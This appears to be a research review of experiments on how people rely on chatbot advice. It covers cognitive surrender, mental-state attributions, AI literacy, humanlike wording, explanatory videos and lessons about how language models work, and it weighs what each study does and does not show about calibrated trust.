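Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured both rates in three experiments. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

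In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o that appeared next to each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

People opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed the chatbot's advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. If half of the advice was wrong, about 46% of the advice they accepted was wrong, only slightly less than the 50% for someone who accepted all of it. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

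The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence because it includes people who had already thought of 10 cents and found that the chatbot agreed. More than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an answer with minimal scrutiny. The figures are consistent with that, but someone who checked the chatbot's answer and made the same mistake would look the same in the data as someone who never checked it. Participants may also have had good reason to expect correct answers, since an ordinary chatbot would probably solve most of these problems. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible.

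Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, about 12 points higher than the 65.3% for people working alone. Their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, was only about 5 points higher.

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them a limit of 30 seconds per question. In the third, with 450 people, some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. The last column of the table is the difference between the two rates, which would be 100 points with perfect calibration:

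| Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Reward and feedback more than doubled how often people rejected wrong advice and made them slightly more likely to accept right advice. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two, because everyone in that group got both. Part of the improvement probably came from extra effort, since these people also did better on a question without the chatbot (64.2% against 42.4%). They still accepted most of the wrong advice. Nobody in this experiment had learned anything new about how language models work, so it is a useful comparison for studies that tried to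 teach people that.

### Which beliefs go with trust

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. After answering, participants saw a choice labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier test-takers and was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as participants' first answers. When the advice differed from their answer, participants switched 58.3% of the time. This is a stricter measure of reliance than Shaw and Nave's because it leaves out people who already agreed with the advice.

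Stated trust only roughly predicted this behaviour. How often people took ChatGPT's advice correlated at 0.58 with how much they said they trusted it on the task, and at 0.41 with how much they said they trusted it in general. These two answers account for about a third and a sixth of the variation in advice-taking, respectively.

Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for ten states related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and pleasure. On a scale from 1 to 100, the average was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice considerably more often, while those who attributed more experience took it slightly less often.

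Participants rated ChatGPT's consciousness separately. Those who rated it higher said they trusted ChatGPT more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't take its advice more often (−0.10). Measuring only stated trust would have suggested that people who believe ChatGPT is conscious rely on it more. So telling people that chatbots have no feelings may do little to reduce over-reliance, even if that is true.

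That inference needs caution, because the study didn't change anyone's beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks, notes that the study doesn't establish that these attributions caused people to accept advice. Taking the advice could instead have affected how participants rated ChatGPT's mind, since about half of them took it before giving their ratings. Shaw and Nave's results on trust have the same weakness. People who scored higher on their trust questionnaire followed wrong advice more often, but participants completed the questionnaire after using the chatbot.

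### Less knowledge, more enthusiasm

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it. When the researchers asked four groups, from business students to LinkedIn users, between 64% and 74% of each predicted the opposite. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

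Across seven studies, Tully and her co-authors generally found the opposite, that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. For example, undergraduates who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge were more willing to use AI for their assignments. The studies measured knowledge with tests of 25 or 17 questions or, when comparing 27 countries, with data on AI education, skills and jobs. They measured receptivity in several ways, including how ready people were to adopt AI, how often they had used it in the past six months, and whether they preferred a person or an AI system to do a task.

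Tully and colleagues propose that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it because it seems magical to them. They give the example of a system that predicts how funny a joke is. Someone who knows little about AI may think that this takes a sense of humour and be awed that a machine can do it, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In the last study, the effect reversed for such tasks, and people who knew more were more receptive.

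This reversal makes it less likely that people with little knowledge just say yes to everything. But it doesn't show that teaching people about AI would make them less keen on it, because none of the studies, as Tully and colleagues describe them, randomly assigned people to learn more. Countries and individuals that differ in knowledge also differ in many other ways. The tests also covered AI in general, including regulation and good practice, so someone with a high score could still hold a given misconception about language models.

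Receptivity, or willingness to use a system, is also different from reliance on its answers, and different beliefs can affect each. A person could be eager to have a chatbot write birthday poems but check every fact it supplies. This distinction may explain why the two sets of results look inconsistent. In the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took more of its advice. In the studies by Tully and colleagues, people who knew more about AI generally considered it more capable but were less keen to use it.

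### Changing the words

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of correcting humanlike wording by giving the correction to some people and not to others. They took published articles about language models or recommendation systems and edited each into two versions with the same content. For example, one version says that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other says that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

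Each participant read seven or eight pages in one of the two styles and answered questions about AI before and after. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors, teachers and other workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. Another group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Hou's team excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 815 participants, including 97 in the catastrophe group.

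They analysed the results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, so unlike an ordinary significance test, it can provide evidence that something had no effect. For both technologies together, the Bayes factors favoured no difference between the two styles on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the Bayes factors favoured no difference on seven measures and were inconclusive on five. There was weak evidence of an effect on the remaining measure, whether AI will equal human teachers.

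The catastrophe articles, by contrast, clearly changed some opinions. Readers thought less well of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and became less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). The safety-testing result is less secure because the questions differed before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. The result on AI's effect on society shows that a single reading session can change opinions, so the null result for wording is not simply due to people's opinions being fixed.

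This is good evidence that swapping "think" for "mechanisms" in a neutral article has little immediate effect on these opinions. As Hou and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that such words are harmless over years of reading. The study also measured opinions about AI in society, not trust in a chatbot's answers. A closer test of trust is a 2024 study by Nanna Inie and colleagues, which, according to Hou's team, found that humanlike language did not affect participants' trust in an AI system. That study measured only stated trust, so we don't know whether the language would have changed how people acted.

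### A video about next-word prediction

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* compared messages that differed in content as well as wording. Participants watched either no video or one of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word, which is the kind of correction that critics of humanlike language recommend.

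In the first experiment, the companion video raised people's ratings of the models' mental capacities but not their reported trust in the models. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the models' output averaged 4.31 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video, with the other two groups in between. People who watched the machine video felt more positive about the technology than people who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70).

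The second experiment measured behaviour. A new group of 604 people watched one of the videos or none, then answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an invented system called Theta. Its answers were right half the time. Half of its responses also contradicted themselves. One said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving in the area is completely banned.

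People gave the same answer as Theta 75.5% of the time, and the videos made no significant difference to this:

| Video | Gave the same answer as Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

Participants' reliance wasn't calibrated either. They agreed with Theta 70.7% of the time when it was right and 79.7% when it was wrong, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many people may get these questions wrong without help. Participants also didn't give an answer before seeing Theta's, so they may have agreed because they already thought the same.

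The machine video had one effect on behaviour. Everyone relied less on responses that contradicted themselves, but the drop was largest among people who had watched the machine video. They agreed with 87.3% of the consistent responses and 57.1% of the inconsistent ones, compared with 85.2% and 62.3% for all groups together.

The study interprets this as greater vigilance, which is reasonable because a contradiction is a good reason to check an answer. But it isn't evidence of better calibration, because in this experiment Theta's final answer was right as often when it contradicted itself as when it didn't. People who avoided the inconsistent responses therefore gave up right answers as well as wrong ones. With a real chatbot, contradictions may well be a sign of error, in which case the same habit could help.

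This experiment also comes closest to testing Mishra's worry that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers will trust it too much. The machine video taught the correct alternative, and overall reliance stayed the same. The test is indirect because the experiment didn't select people who held the lookup belief or compare them with others.

### Lessons about how models work

A short video may be too little, so some researchers have tried teaching. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru (2025) gave some secondary-school students a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong suggestions about half the time, and reading the text didn't significantly reduce this. Students who had read it also ignored more of the correct suggestions.

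Reward and feedback had the opposite effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. The two studies used different participants and puzzles, so the comparison is loose. A plausible reason for the difference is that a lesson on how models work explains why an answer might be wrong but doesn't identify the wrong answers. Feedback after each question showed people when their own judgement had failed, and the reward gave them a reason to work out the next answer themselves.

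In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) had students train a language model themselves. Their program, the Little Language Machine, runs in a web browser and trains a transformer with a few million parameters on the student's computer. The student picks a text, such as Shakespeare or children's stories, and within minutes sees the model's output change from random characters to more or less coherent sentences.

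The 162 participants were first-year students at a Finnish university, taking an introductory computing course that had not yet covered machine learning. Before and after a homework task with the program, they explained in their own words why language models sometimes produce incorrect or strange text. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10, while explanations based on the training data rose from 20 to 62.

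The change in students' answers is large, but its cause is less certain. The study had no comparison group that did a different task, and students answered the same questions twice within a week. In between, they wrote about how training changed the model's behaviour, which may have prompted them to mention training in their second answers.

Some answers that count as progress are also doubtful explanations of commercial chatbots. Students often wrote that the training data were too small or the training too short. That is true of a model trained on a laptop in minutes, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a commercial model can make things up even after training on a huge amount of error-free text. A student who blames a poor web search is wrong about a model without tools but may be right about a product that searches the web. So the exercise may have replaced one overgeneralisation with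 another, although the new one is closer to how a model gets its weights.

Pope and Tedre measured explanations but didn't test whether the students later used chatbots differently. Puppart and Aru's result is a reason not to assume that the students did.

### Knowing that errors happen and spotting one

To accept right answers and reject wrong ones, a user needs some sign of whether each answer is likely to be right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a language model's answers when they read its usual explanations, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence in each answer, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

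Unlike a general warning, this approach varies the message from answer to answer. But the study measured how likely people thought each answer was to be right, and someone may doubt an answer and still use it. The approach also depends on how well the model's confidence predicts whether its answer is correct. Orgad and colleagues tested detectors based on output probabilities, and these were far from perfect, so a user who followed such a signal would still accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones.

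General distrust of language models does more harm as the models improve. Suppose someone who would get 46% of a set of questions right on her own uses a model that gets 90% right. If a warning leads her to replace ten of the model's answers, chosen at random, with her own, she loses about nine right answers and gains four or five, so she ends up with about four fewer. If the model were right only half the time, she would lose about five and gain four or five, so the warning would barely lower her score.

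In most of these experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. That makes over-reliance easy to measure, but it hides most of what people lose by distrusting good advice. A correction that looks harmless or mildly useful in such a test could make people worse off when they use a more accurate chatbot. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiments with advice that is wrong one time in ten.

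How long these effects last is unknown. Participants in the video experiments and in Hou's study answered questions in the same session, and Pope and Tedre's students did so within a week. The second video experiment, nine months after the first, found that the companion video still changed beliefs, but it used new participants and so didn't test whether the effect lasted. Opinions were also shifting without the videos. Among the ten capacities that both experiments covered, ratings of cognitive ones such as remembering fell from 5.58 to 5.22 on the 7-point scale.

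Using a system may also correct beliefs. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who hadn't yet worked with Theta, an unreliable assistant, rated the cognitive capacities of language models at 5.83. Those who had already worked through eight questions with it rated them at 5.41. There was a similar drop among people who had watched the tool video, but not among those who had watched the machine video. The experiment doesn't show which feature of Theta's answers lowered the ratings.

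None of these studies measured whether correcting a misconception changes people's trust in AI researchers or companies. Hou's study came closest. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm, and humanlike wording made little or no difference to where they ranked the developer. But these rankings don't measure trust, since a person can hold a company responsible for its chatbot's mistakes and still believe what its researchers publish.
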